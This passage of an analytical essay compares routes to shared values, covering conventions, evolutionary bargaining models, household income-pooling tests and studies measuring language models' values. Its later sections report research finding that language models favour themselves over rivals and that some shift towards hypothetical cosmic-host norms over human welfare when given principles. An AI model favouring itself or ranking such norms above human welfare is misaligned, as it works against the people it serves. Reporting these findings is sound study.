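Some mergers are less complete. A might adopt F + L but keep a copy of its old utility function, with instructions to restore it if B ever restores its own. As long as neither does, the agents would build the same things and give the same reasons for building them. But A would still be party to a bargain, because its attachment to libraries would depend on B's attachment to forests. Similarly, countries that form a federation but keep the right to secede may share a government and a budget for generations, yet each can still threaten to leave if the others stop doing their part.

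## Shared norms that grow out of repeated interaction

A and B must agree on terms before they can merge, but many agreements arise without negotiation. Nobody negotiated the rule that strangers form a queue, for example, and most people who follow it have never thought about its terms. After enough encounters, agents who never bargain can end up with the terms that bargainers would have chosen. People can also strike a deal or give in to pressure, and decades later they or their children sincerely believe in the result.

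### Agreements that nobody made

David Lewis's *Convention* (1969) explains how a group can follow a rule as if by agreement without anyone having agreed to it. In one of his examples, a telephone call is cut off. If both people ring back, both find the line busy, and if both wait, the call does not resume. Neither much minds who rings, as long as exactly one does. If the original caller rang back last time, each has a reason to expect the same this time, and every success strengthens the expectation.

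Lewis calls a regularity like this a convention if everyone follows it, expects the others to follow it, and prefers to follow it if the others do. There must also be an alternative that people would have followed if the others had, such as the rule that the person who received the call rings back. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on.

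The idea that shared norms grow out of repeated interaction goes back to David Hume, as H. Peyton Young (2015) points out in *The Evolution of Social Norms*. Hume described two men who row a boat together by agreement, though neither has promised anything. He thought that property rules also arose without promises, gradually, as people repeatedly found it inconvenient to break them.

A model can show that agents reach a bargainer's terms without bargaining only if the agents' interests conflict. The rowers meet part of the definition of bargaining, because each rows only as long as the other does, but they have hardly anything to bargain over, since both want the boat to move. A and B have conflicting interests, because each would like better terms than the even trade and B would like to cheat.

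### Dividing a cake

Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* (1996) uses a game that Nash devised. Two players each demand a share of a cake without knowing the other's demand. If the demands total no more than the whole cake, both players get what they demanded. Otherwise neither gets anything. Game theorists call this a bargaining game, but D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, call the name a misnomer because nobody negotiates.

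Rationality alone doesn't determine how much of a cake each of two bargainers should demand. Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, point out that Jack can reasonably demand 90% if he expects Jill to demand 10%. If Jill also expects Jack to demand 90%, neither can do better by changing their own demand. The same is true of any other pair of demands that adds up to the whole cake. Yet people who play this game in experiments split the cake equally. Skyrms asked whether biological or cultural evolution could explain why.

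His simplest model has three kinds of player. Modest players demand a third of the cake, fair players a half and greedy players two thirds. They meet at random in a very large population. The population changes according to the "replicator dynamics", under which each strategy's share of the next generation is its present share multiplied by its average payoff and divided by the population's average payoff.

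Suppose a third of the population follows each strategy. Modest players always get a third of a cake. Fair players get half a cake unless they meet a greedy player, so they also average a third. Greedy players get two thirds from modest players and nothing from anyone else, for an average of two ninths. They therefore shrink to 25% of the next generation and 19% of the one after that. With fewer greedy players, fair players grow from 33% to 37.5% and then 43%, and eventually take over.

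Other starting points can lead to a population that is half modest and half greedy, in which both kinds average a third of a cake. A fair newcomer would average only a quarter, because it would get nothing when it met a greedy player, so fair players can't spread. This population is stable even though it wastes a third of the cake on average.

Alexander and Skyrms ran a version with ten dimes and a full range of demands from 100,000 random starting points. The population ended in equal division in 62,209 runs. In 27,469 runs, it ended in a mixture where two thirds of the players demand four dimes and one third demand six. The remaining runs ended in more unequal mixtures.

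Skyrms had got a much stronger result by assuming that players meet their own kind more often than by chance. This helps fair players most, because two fair players use the whole cake. If a strategy's share of the population is r and the level of correlation is e, the probability that one of its players meets another rises from r to r + e(1 − r). With an e of 0.2, players who make up 30% of the population meet their own kind 44% of the time. When e is 0.2, the mixture of modest and greedy players virtually disappears.

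D'Arms and colleagues object that the explanation then depends heavily on a correlation that may not be realistic. Players might sort themselves differently, because a greedy player gets nothing from another greedy player and so has good reason to look for modest ones.

Alexander and Skyrms found that the correlation can arise by itself if people deal with their neighbours. They placed 10,000 players on a square grid. Each player divided ten dimes with each of its eight neighbours, then copied the most successful neighbour if that neighbour had done better. Equal division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. In all the exceptions, fewer than 17 players demanded half at the start.

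Equal division spreads from the edges of clusters. Suppose a block of players who demand five dimes borders an area where others demand four or six. A player at the border who demands six can get it from at most five neighbours on its own side, earning at most 30 dimes, and gets nothing from the three who demand five. Each of those three misses out on only one division and earns 35. The demand for six therefore can't spread into the block, and the player at the border switches to five.

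Alexander and Skyrms also varied their assumptions separately. When players imitated any of their more successful neighbours, with a preference for the most successful, 9,973 of 10,000 runs ended in equal division, compared with 9,972 under the original rule. When each player instead met a new random set of players every generation, the number fell to just under 7,000 with either rule. So the result depends much more on who meets whom than on how players imitate. This is a good reply to D'Arms and colleagues for populations where players keep the same neighbours, but less so for those where greedy players can travel in search of modest ones.

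### Young's model of two unequal sides

Everyone in Skyrms's population is in the same position, so almost any theory of bargaining would also recommend an equal split. Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) is a harder test because it has two groups whose members may want different things.

We can apply his model to forests and libraries by imagining an archipelago with many agents like A, who have 10 units of land and want forests, and many like B, who have 20 units and want libraries. Each year, one A-type meets one B-type. The A-type offers 30 libraries and demands forest on some number of the B-type's units, while the B-type demands to keep some number for libraries. If the demands total more than 20 units, they make no deal. Each agent looks at a random sample of recent demands from the other side and makes whichever demand would have done best against that sample. Occasionally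 an agent makes a mistake or tries something new.

Suppose everyone has long followed the plot-for-plot deal, in which the B-type plants 10 units, and then a few A-types demand 11. A B-type that insists on keeping 10 units gains 20 libraries from an ordinary partner and nothing from an A-type that demands 11. If it keeps only 9, it gains 19 from either. It should therefore concede if more than 5% of the demands in its sample are for 11 units. An A-type has more to lose, because settling for 9 units would reduce its gain from 20 forests to 17. It should concede only if more than 15% of the B-types in its sample held out for another unit.

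The plot-for-plot deal is thus easier to upset in favour of the A-types than in favour of the B-types. The table shows how common extra demands from the other side must be before each type gives up one more unit.

| Units that the B-type plants | A-type concedes above | B-type concedes above |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (plot for plot) | 15% | 5% |
| 14 (Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution) | 9.4% | 6.3% |
| 16⅔ (Nash's solution) | 7.5% | 7.5% |
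| 19 | 6.4% | 9.1% |

A convention is only as secure as the side with the lower threshold for giving way, so the most secure convention is the one where both sides' thresholds are equal. This is Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the two sides' gains, because that product is largest where a small change in the terms raises one side's gain by the same percentage as it lowers the other's. Young proved that as mistakes become rarer and the possible demands more finely spaced, a population whose members are equally well informed spends almost all its time near this convention.

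Better-informed agents get better terms. If B-types sampled three times as many past demands as A-types, the same percentage of their sample would represent three times as many mistakes. The plot-for-plot deal would then be the most secure, because making either side concede would take the same number of mistakes.

Each agent in the archipelago needs to know only its own gains and a few past demands, not what the other side wants or anything about Nash's work. The B-types' land still affects the terms, as it would in a negotiation. With 10 units of land each, they could plant at most 10 in return for the 30 libraries, but with 20 units each, they end up planting about 16⅔.

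### How far the result depends on the model

A sceptic could say that Young chose assumptions that lead to Nash's solution, since some changes to the model lead elsewhere. If the two sides must name the same complete contract, rather than just make compatible demands, random mistakes favour Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution. Nash's solution returns if agents experiment only with contracts that would benefit them if others went along. The outcome also moves away from Nash's solution if agents have an outside option and treat anything below it as a loss.

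The result also holds under some other changes. In *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999) let some agents respond to the other side's likely response instead of its past demands. This can be an advantage, but if everyone is equally well informed about the past, Nash's solution is still the only long-run outcome. The result therefore doesn't require all agents to be equally unsophisticated, though it still depends on particular rules for demands and mistakes.

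A further objection is that convergence may take a long time. Young had shown that random experiments would eventually lead even Skyrms's population of strangers to equal division. But Alexander and Skyrms calculate that for this to happen in a population of 10,000 that has settled into the mixture of fours and sixes, 1,334 players who demand six would have to try demanding five at the same moment. The wait may be much shorter in the archipelago if samples are small. Starting from the plot-for-plot deal, for example, a B-type that looks at only 20 past demands will concede after seeing two extra demands.

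Actual norms often stay unchanged for a long time. Young says in his review that customary shares for landowners and tenants can persist for many years while economic conditions change. When norms do change, they tend to change suddenly. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, then almost entirely stopped within a generation. A population may therefore live for decades under terms that its members would not negotiate if they started afresh.

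The terms may also reflect a group's past more than the strength of the two people who meet. *Power by Association* (2015) models bargaining between members of two recognisable groups. One powerful member makes favourable terms more likely for everyone in that member's group, even if most members of the two groups are alike in every relevant way. A powerful person can also get less than a weaker partner because an existing convention disadvantages the powerful person's group. Two people who bargained as individuals would have no reason to agree to such terms.

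### Between bargain and convergence

Each exchange in the archipelago is still a trade, because A-types build libraries to get forests and would stop if they no longer got them. But no one bargained over the terms, even though the convention resembles the result of a negotiation. Schelling's tacit bargainers watch each other and try to influence what the other does next, whereas Young's agents respond to a record of other people's demands without trying to influence the process.

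Skyrms's players are harder to classify because the replicator equation fits two stories. In the biological story, players inherit their strategies, and those who get more cake have more offspring. A fair player demands half because its parent did, not to get a response from others. If it also inherits a taste for equal division, it shares that value with other fair players by convergence through selection. In the cultural story, players imitate whoever is doing well, and a strategy does well because of how others respond to it. A player who adopts a value for that reason doesn't meet the definition of convergence. Because the same equation describes both cases, even a complete record of how the strategy spread wouldn't show whether the players came to share a value by convergence.

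A habit of demanding half is also not yet a value. D'Arms and colleagues have substantial doubts about the connection between the habit and a concept of justice. A player might demand half only because it wants as much cake as it can get. To share a final value, the players would have to care about equal division itself and, for example, object when strangers they will never meet divide a cake unfairly.

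### Naming conventions among language models

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested whether language models would form conventions without being told to. In the main experiment, 24 copies of the same model met in random pairs. Each chose a "name" from a list of ten letters, gaining 100 points if the two choices matched and losing 50 if they didn't. The prompt described the last five encounters but didn't mention a wider population.

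The researchers used three of Meta's Llama models and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, all now several generations old. Every population settled on a single letter, and all but those running Llama 2, the oldest model, did so by the 15th round. The researchers counted rounds in a way that allows comparison between populations of different sizes. Populations of up to 200 agents also agreed on a letter, as did groups choosing from all 26 letters.

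If the letters were interchangeable, each would win about equally often over many runs, but some won far more often than others. Individual agents sometimes started with a favourite, overwhelmingly choosing A when given the whole alphabet. But populations also developed preferences that their agents did not have at first. When choosing between Q and M, agents with no memory picked each about half the time, yet their populations favoured M.

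The researchers traced this preference to small asymmetries in how agents reacted to their past encounters. Llama 3.1 agents nearly always repeated a letter after a match and switched after a mismatch. But after two mismatches, they chose M 85% of the time following one history and Q only 45% of the time following the same history with the letters swapped. By the third encounter, agents chose M about 56% of the time overall, and further encounters amplified the difference.

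Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a minority could overturn a convention. To a population that had settled on one letter, they added committed agents, who always used the other. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% in a Llama 3 population to 67% in a Llama 2 population. A convention on the stronger letter took more committed agents to overturn. In Llama 3.1 populations, a convention on the weaker letter collapsed without any committed agents.

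Two populations with no contact could therefore settle on the same letter because they run the same model, even if testing agents individually would not have revealed the preference. Their shared model would be the common cause of the agreement, but it would take effect only through interaction. Without such a bias, isolated groups should often end up with different conventions, as Young says human communities do.

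The naming conventions were not values, because the agents were instructed to earn points and used the letters only as a means of doing so. The agents also had nothing to bargain over, since none of them lost anything if the group chose M instead of Q. The experiment shows that language models can settle on common behaviour without a plan, but not that they would come to share values or agree on fair terms when their goals conflict.

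### From concession to conviction

Other shared norms begin with one side giving way to another. In their Forethought essay, Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that people with unusual moral views risk disapproval and find it harder to trade and cooperate. This gives them a reason to conform outwardly, and doing so can eventually change what they believe.

The essay's main example is polygamy in the Mormon Church, which was a defining religious practice for much of the 19th century. The US government put intense pressure on the church to end it, and Congress passed a law that dissolved the church as a corporation and provided for the seizure of much of its property. In 1890 the church's president, Wilford Woodruff, announced a revelation that plural marriage should stop. Utah became a state six years later. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy.

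If the church gave up polygamy so that the government would relent, and the government relented for that reason, the two sides made a bargain, although the government had used threats to worsen the church's disagreement point. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the timing of Woodruff's revelation convenient. But he may have sincerely believed in it, in which case his motives were mixed from the start.

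Moorhouse and MacAskill mention countries that abolished slavery under British pressure, peoples who converted after being conquered, and the spread of democratic values in Germany and Japan after the Second World War. Not all of these were bargains, since the losing side sometimes could not negotiate. Rawls thought religious toleration in Europe began as a truce and later became a principle that both sides believed in.

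Critch describes the same process when he remarks that evolution and discussion can turn instrumental values into final ones, and he adds that the reverse can happen too. For example, someone who went to church because she shared her neighbours' faith might lose that faith but keep going as part of a bargain, because they would otherwise stop buying from her shop.

### When the bargain ends

An agent's values can change gradually while its behaviour stays the same. Suppose A and B have 10 units of land each and repeat the even trade every year. A starts to value libraries, counting each one as worth w forests, where w starts at zero and rises by 0.02 a year. As in the earlier example of overlapping values, A would build libraries without a deal once w passed one third, which happens in the 17th year.

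An observer would see no change that year, because A builds 30 libraries and B plants 30 forests, as they always have. But A would now build its libraries even if B planted no forests, so it is no longer building them in exchange for anything. A's values are still far from B's, because B cares only about libraries and A still values a library at only about a third of a forest.

The change also weakens A's position. B has been planting forests only because A would otherwise stop building libraries. If B learns that A would now build them anyway, B can use its own land for libraries too. There would then be 40 libraries and no forests, and A's utility would fall from about 40 to less than 14. So a bargain can end because one party has come to value what it was providing in exchange.

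A large group can come to share a norm it first accepted as a concession without any member changing their mind. Some Mormons in 1890 had to give up polygamy while still believing in it, but their great-grandchildren grew up in monogamous families and had nothing to give up. If people raised with the new norm replaced 2% of a church's members every year, they would make up half the membership after about 35 years. The share of members who held the norm as a concession would fall gradually, so there would be no single date on which the church's position stopped being one.

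### Present motives or history

Whether an agreement is still a bargain should depend on the parties' present motives. If A would keep building libraries whatever B did, calling the libraries A's side of a deal would be misleading, however the arrangement began. Present motives also indicate what would happen if the pressure ended. If polygamy became legal, a member who gave it up only to satisfy the government might want it back, while one who thinks it wrong would not.

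If someone keeps following a norm after the original reason has gone, however, that doesn't show that they value it for its own sake. Young gives the example of retirement in the United States, where the social security system originally encouraged people to retire at 65. A change in the law in the early 1960s made expected benefits essentially the same for retirement at any age from 62 to 65, yet retirements continued to peak at 65 until well into the 1990s. People had come to think of 65 as the normal age and used it as a guide. They probably didn't value retiring at that age for its own sake. A might likewise continue building libraries out of habit after B had gone, without having acquired a new final value.

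Convergence, by contrast, depends on how agents came to hold a value, so if A learned to love libraries by trading them, A has not converged with B. But this historical test needs a limit, because if any exchange in a value's past ruled out convergence, hardly anyone would have converged on anything. Children often learn to share because their parents praise them for it, and many moral traditions owe something to conquest or trade.

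A reasonable limit is to consider only each agent's own history, not the value's whole history. A Mormon who grew up believing that polygamy is wrong can have converged with other Americans, even though the church once conceded under threat. An ancestor who gave up polygamy to satisfy the government and later came to disapprove of it has not converged, even if the two would defend their view in the same words. Treating them differently seems odd, but they did come to agree with their neighbours in different ways.

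The ancestor might also have reconsidered the question later and found an argument that would have persuaded him without any pressure. His conviction would then have a new basis, and we could fairly say he had converged. But years of living by the new rule may have changed which arguments he found persuasive, so even he might not know whether the argument alone would have convinced him.

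## What behaviour can reveal about the route taken

The finished landscape doesn't show which route A and B took, but an observer can look at how A responds when B's behaviour or circumstances change, because that response would depend on the route.

### Four changes and five mechanisms

When each agent has 10 units of land, five mechanisms can lead them to 30 forests and 30 libraries: convergence on F + L, an explicit trade, correlated choice, agreement through prediction, and a merger on F + L. In the middle three, A still wants only forests and B only libraries.

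Suppose B stops planting forests and builds 10 libraries instead. An A that values both goods equally, whether through convergence or a merger, keeps building libraries. An A that was trading goes back to planting forests. An A that relied on correlated choice also goes back to forests once it learns what B has done, but it may stop building libraries before then. If the two agents match 95% of the time, the reasoning that led B to stop has probably led A to stop as well. Trade would not explain why they stopped together without any news of each other. An A that relied on prediction stops only if it foresees B's change.

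Now suppose B keeps planting forests but comes to want only forests. If A is trading with B and learns of this, it stops building libraries, because B will now plant 30 forests for its own reasons. A also stops under correlated choice and prediction. If A's utility function is F + L, it keeps building. This change can be more informative than a broken deal. B is still delivering its forests, so if A stops, it was building libraries only because B wanted them.

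If B's land doubles to 20 units, A builds 30 libraries on every route, so the observer has to watch B's land. Agents with shared values plant forest on all of it, and so do agents who merged on F + L before the land grew. Traders who follow Nash's solution produce 50 forests and 33⅓ libraries in total. Correlated choice and prediction can support any number of forests from 10, because A must get at least what it could plant alone, to 60, the most B can plant.

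Finally, suppose fog stops each agent from seeing what the other does. A trade without a court or trusted witness collapses, because each agent gains 10 by cheating and the other can't respond. Correlated choice is unaffected, since those agents never saw each other. Agreement through prediction lasts as long as each agent has a good enough model of the other. If B's predictions are right 90% of the time, A should keep building as long as it thinks there is at least a 42% chance that B still decides as it did before. This follows from the earlier condition e(2c − 1) > 1/3, where e is the chance that B has not changed and c is the accuracy of B's predictions, here 0.9.

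| | B stops planting forests | B comes to want only forests | B's land doubles | Neither can see the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convergence | A keeps building libraries | A keeps building | 60 forests, 30 libraries | A keeps building |
| Explicit trade | A plants forests | A plants forests | 50 forests, 33⅓ libraries | A plants forests |
| Correlated choice | A plants forests once it learns, or stops when B does | A plants forests once it learns | between 10 and 60 forests | A keeps building |
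| Prediction | A plants forests if it foresees the change | A plants forests if it foresees the change | between 10 and 60 forests | A keeps building while its model of B is good |
| Merged utility function | A keeps building libraries | A keeps building | 60 forests, 30 libraries | A keeps building |

The rows for convergence and a merged utility function are identical, so none of these changes can distinguish the two. An observer would need some other sign of a past bargain, such as weights that shift after an irrelevant event. The fog is the most useful change for distinguishing an explicit trade from the two kinds of cooperation at a distance.

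A would also pass every test for convergence if it valued a library at half a forest, because it would build libraries without a deal. The observer could detect the difference by changing what the land yields. If a unit of A's land could hold only 1.5 libraries, A would still build them if it valued both goods equally. If it valued a library at half a forest, the 1.5 libraries would be worth only 0.75 of a forest to it, so it would plant a forest instead.

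Changing the yields can also expose a trade while both agents are keeping to it. Suppose A's land deteriorates until a unit holds only half a library. Agents who value both goods equally then plant forests everywhere, for a total of 40. Traders can still gain from an exchange, because A gives up two forests for each library it builds and B gives up three. Under Nash's solution, A uses all its land for five libraries and B plants about 4.2 of its units, giving 12.5 forests and 10.8 libraries. Each agent does slightly better than the 10 it would have alone. If A valued both goods equally, it would plant only forests.

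### How the tests can mislead

Giving B more land may reveal no sign of bargaining even when the agents are bargaining. Under Nash's solution, B planted 16⅔ of its 20 units. That number maximises the product of the agents' gains however much land B has, because extra land adds as many libraries to what B could have alone as to what it could have with the deal.

If B has less than 16⅔ units of land, the best it can do under Nash's solution is to plant forests on all of it. As its land grows from 10 to 16⅔ units, forests rise from 30 to 50 and libraries stay at 30, as they would under shared values. B starts using land for libraries only when it has more than 16⅔ units. The observer would also learn nothing from shrinking B's land until it fell below 6 units, when A would start using some of its own land for forests.

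Bargaining power has no visible effect in this range because the agents are so good at different things. Starting from full specialisation, adding one forest means giving up three libraries, and adding one library means giving up three forests, so the terms of trade can shift a long way before any plot changes use.

The range of land sizes over which the observer cannot tell a bargain from shared values depends on how the agents bargain. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule, the agents specialise fully only when B has exactly 10 units. With 12 units, B would plant about 10.95 and keep the rest for libraries, whereas an agent with shared values would plant all 12. The observer would also recognise a plot-for-plot deal at once. So if the agents stay fully specialised as B's land grows to 15 units, the observer can rule out some kinds of bargain but not Nash's.

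Agents can also seem to be bargaining when they aren't. So far, the converged agents have valued every forest equally, however many there are. Suppose instead that A and B share the utility function √F + √L, so that each forest matters more when forests are scarce. They still produce 30 of each. But if B switches to building 10 libraries, A turns a third of its land over to forest to replace some of the forests that both agents value, and builds 20 libraries instead of 30. An observer might mistake this for retaliation.

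A third party could help the observer distinguish these explanations. If a neighbour planted 30 forests to replace B's, an A that cared about scarcity would go back to building 30 libraries. An A that was trading would not, because B would still be giving it nothing and it would get the neighbour's forests whatever it built.

### One household or two bargainers

Economists face a similar problem with families. They can observe what a couple buys but not why. The unitary model treats the couple as a single consumer with one utility function and one budget. The collective model gives each partner a separate utility function and assumes only that they reach an efficient outcome. The weight on each partner's utility depends on factors such as each partner's earnings.

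Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, tested a prediction of models in which a couple has common preferences. The prediction, which economists call income pooling, is that what the couple buys should depend only on their total income, not on who receives it.

The forests and libraries example shows where the prediction comes from. Suppose there are 10 units of A's kind of land and 20 of B's kind. If B owns all 20, Nash's solution gives 50 forests and 33⅓ libraries. If 10 of those units pass to A, the total amount of land is the same, but without a deal A could now have 40 forests and B only 10 libraries. Nash's solution then gives 60 forests and 30 libraries. Agents with shared values would have produced 60 forests and 30 libraries in both cases.

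This is hard to test on real couples because income is seldom independent of the behaviour that economists want to explain. A woman who earns more may have less time to cook, for example, and so spend more on restaurants whether or not her earnings give her more say. Lundberg and her co-authors therefore used a change in British policy as a natural experiment. In the late 1970s, the government replaced tax allowances for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a child benefit that it paid in cash to mothers. By the end of 1980 the benefit was worth about £500 a year to a family with two children, or roughly 8% of average male earnings.

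The evidence comes from a national survey of household spending. Such surveys rarely record who eats the food or watches the television, but they do list clothing for men, women and children separately. After the change, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. This is what we would expect if receiving the money gave mothers more influence, and it contradicts income pooling.

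But the policy also changed the form of the payment. A tax allowance arrives unnoticed in a pay packet, while child benefit was paid in cash under a name that may have encouraged parents to spend it on children. Even a couple with entirely shared values might have responded to the name. Spending on women's clothing might also have been rising for unrelated reasons. Later work with household-level data did not find similar shifts among couples without children, who received no benefit. This makes a general change in fashion less likely, but it does not rule out an effect of the benefit's name or form.

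Finding no effect would also have been hard to interpret. In the version with 10 units each, if an outsider transfers some of B's land to A, the landscape under Nash's solution stays at 30 forests and 30 libraries until A has received more than four of B's units. A couple in this position would pass a test of income pooling even though they were bargaining. An effect can also become harder to detect over time, because couples who marry after a policy changes can take the new policy into account when they settle their terms.

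Martin Browning and Pierre-André Chiappori, in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations* (1998), tested how couples respond to prices. Suppose the price of coffee rises by a pound and a couple gets just enough extra money to stay as well off as before. If the couple behaves as a single consumer, its wine purchases will change by the same amount as its coffee purchases would if the price of wine rose by a pound and it were compensated in the same way. This is because the quantity of each good it buys is the rate at which e, the least it must spend to stay equally well off, rises with that good's price. Both effects are the same second derivative of e, taken in a different order.

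Couples who bargain can break this symmetry, because a price change may also affect their relative power. If one partner earns a living from selling coffee, a higher price gives that partner more say. In the collective model, the effect of price j on purchases of good i is

S_ij = K_ij + r_i s_j,

where K is symmetric, s_j is how much the price affects the balance of power and r_i is how much the balance of power affects purchases. Any departure from symmetry must work through this single balance, so it has a distinctive pattern. A price that shifts power twice as much as another has twice as large an extra effect on every good. Researchers need at least five goods to test for this pattern, because with fewer any set of responses would fit it.

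Browning and Chiappori applied both tests to surveys of Canadian households from 1974 to 1992. Single people's purchases were consistent with the symmetry expected of one consumer. Couples' purchases were not, but they were consistent with the looser pattern of the collective model. The comparison with singles is the strength of this design, because if symmetry had failed for everyone, the most likely explanation would have been that the statistical model of demand was wrong.

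The same statistical model could still fit single people better than couples, who share meals and heating and may combine goods in more complicated ways. Data consistent with a looser model also support it only modestly. Even if the explanation is right, the test shows that the weights on the partners' utilities change, not that the partners negotiated them. Partners who settled on fixed weights years ago would show the same symmetry as a single consumer, as would agents with a merged utility function. So household tests can detect a bargain whose terms still respond to power, but couples who pass them may have either shared values or an old bargain.

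### Measuring the values of AI models

Researchers who study the values of AI systems have mostly measured whether models prefer the same things. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. Examples include receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and then fitted a utility function to each model's answers. In their method, the probability that a model chooses x over y is

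Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²)).

Here μ is an outcome's average utility, σ is how much that utility varies between answers, and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If μ_x is higher than μ_y by one combined standard deviation, for example, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models, as measured by a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, had more similar utilities, even when they came from different developers. They call this trend "utility convergence" and suspect that it comes from overlapping training data.

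Part of the increase in similarity could come from larger models' utilities being measured with less noise. Suppose all the models had identical preferences, but random noise made up half the variation in small models' measured utilities and a tenth of the variation in large models'. The small models' measured utilities would then correlate with one another at 0.5, and the large models' at 0.9. The study did find that larger models answered more consistently, so reduced noise probably explains some of the increase.

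In the same study, the researchers tried to separate final values from instrumental ones. They described 20 situations in which one of two starting points was more likely to lead to a good result. Larger models' preferences between the starting points better fitted the idea that the models valued them for their likely results. The fit was poor when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities instead. Some of the agreement between models may therefore be about means, which is weak evidence of convergence.

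### Why shared training data matters

Similar preferences would be strong evidence of convergence if the models had reached them separately. Suppose one hypothesis is that any capable reasoner would arrive at a certain ranking, and another is that models absorb the ranking from their training data. If two models learned from the same data, the chance that they agree on a question might be 90% under both hypotheses. Agreement would then favour neither, no matter how many questions they agreed on. If the models learned from unrelated data, the chance might still be 90% under the reasoning hypothesis but only 50% under the absorption hypothesis. Each agreement would then favour the reasoning hypothesis by 1.8 to 1, and agreement on ten separate questions would favour it by about 357 to 1.

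Models share more than the text they learn from. *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure* (2025), a study of how language models change their opinions, attributes the growing similarity between models to overlapping data, shared alignment training methods and the repeated use of synthetic data. Synthetic data is text written by other models, so one model can learn its preferences partly from another. Copies of a model can also agree because of small biases in how they respond to one another, as the isolated populations that formed naming conventions did.

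None of this means that the models bargained. If the shared preferences are final values, the models have converged through a common cause, not independently.

Comparing models from different countries helps only a little. *Growth First, Care Second?* (2026) compared how GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash ranked values in responses to everyday dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. All three put exploration and growth ahead of benevolence and connection in every forum. Their developers are American and Chinese, but companies in both countries train models on text from the public web. A better experiment would train models from scratch on separate bodies of text and then compare their preferences. Agreement would be more informative the less the writers of those texts had in common.

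### Whether the measurements capture values

A model's measured preferences also depend on the task it is doing. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five contexts. The models either simply answered the question or wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Across more than 1.2 million choices, context changed the answers far more than rewording did.

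The models' broad ordering of 50 outcomes stayed much the same. But the rate at which a model would exchange one outcome for another, such as lives in one region for lives in another, changed by a median factor of 2.47. For A, that would be like valuing a library at one forest when writing an essay and at 2.47 forests when writing for Reddit. Nobody would notice this change from how A and B use their land, because B should plant forests as long as a library is worth less than three of them. But if A started at two forests per library, the same change would take it to almost five, and A would want libraries on B's land as well.

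Trhlik and colleagues also asked the models to compare 15 countries. When answering a plain question, all five leaned more towards countries in the Global North than they did on average, and more towards the Global South when writing a video script. A plain question is therefore not a neutral way to find out what a model prefers. Two models could also agree in one context and disagree in another, so anyone who claims that they have converged should specify the context.

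Some preferences look alike but are not the same value. According to *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models tend to favour themselves over rivals. If each model favours itself, they rank the same outcomes differently, as A and B would if each wanted forests on its own land. The preference is easy to redirect. When researchers told Llama, Qwen and Mistral models that they were a rival model, each came to favour the rival, though a fourth model did not fully reverse its preference.

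Bargaining requires agents to work for what they want, and models may not work for the outcomes they say they prefer. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models. The fitted utilities correctly predicted about 94% of held-out choices. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate Chinese into English. They told each model that if its work won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, which the model had ranked high in some cases and low in others.

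Other models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. Work for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, indistinguishable from chance. The models could do better, since their work won 76.8% of the time after a direct appeal to try hard. The sponsor also had some effect on their work. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5% of the time against work for no stated cause.

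The models may have doubted that any sponsor existed, or may respond to rewards differently in longer tasks. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models chose their highest-ranked option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire. But a model gives up nothing by naming a painting, whereas a trader has to use its land for something it doesn't want. Zhou and Ackerman's result is a reason to doubt that these models would do that for the outcomes they say they prefer. An observer who applied the table's tests to such a model might see it carry on whatever its partner did, and wrongly infer that it shared the partner's values.

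### Distinct attractors

Models from different developers also differ in consistent ways. *ecl pilled models write constitutions for asi* describes an exploratory experiment with 30 fictional moral dilemmas. In each, a model could favour human welfare, the reduction of suffering, or the norms of Bostrom's cosmic host. Without further instructions, Anthropic's Claude models tended to favour human welfare, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4 tended to favour reducing suffering.

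The experimenter then gave the models a set of principles written on the assumption that a cosmic host very probably exists. Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the host's norms 17 percentage points more often, and Claude Opus 4.6 only 3 points more often. The Claude and GPT models returned to tendencies that the post calls "family-specific attractors". Most of the results come from only three runs, and the tendencies can change between versions. Opus 4.6 was about 20 points less focused on human welfare than Opus 4.5, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was closer to its rivals than Gemini 3 Pro was.

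These differences are compatible with the similarity that Mazeika and colleagues measured, because a list of 500 varied outcomes includes many easy comparisons. Models can agree on those while disagreeing about dilemmas that set one good against another. The differences also point to developer training as a second common cause of agreement. Text from the web may make all models more alike, and each developer's training makes its own models still more alike. Agreement between two Claude models is therefore even weaker evidence of independent convergence than agreement between Claude and GPT.

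Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, some between copies of one model and some between different models. They converted each response into a list of 384 numbers that represents its content and style. When copies of the same model debated, their responses ended up in a region characteristic of that model. When different models debated, their last responses were on average 23.6% closer together than when each had debated a copy of itself.

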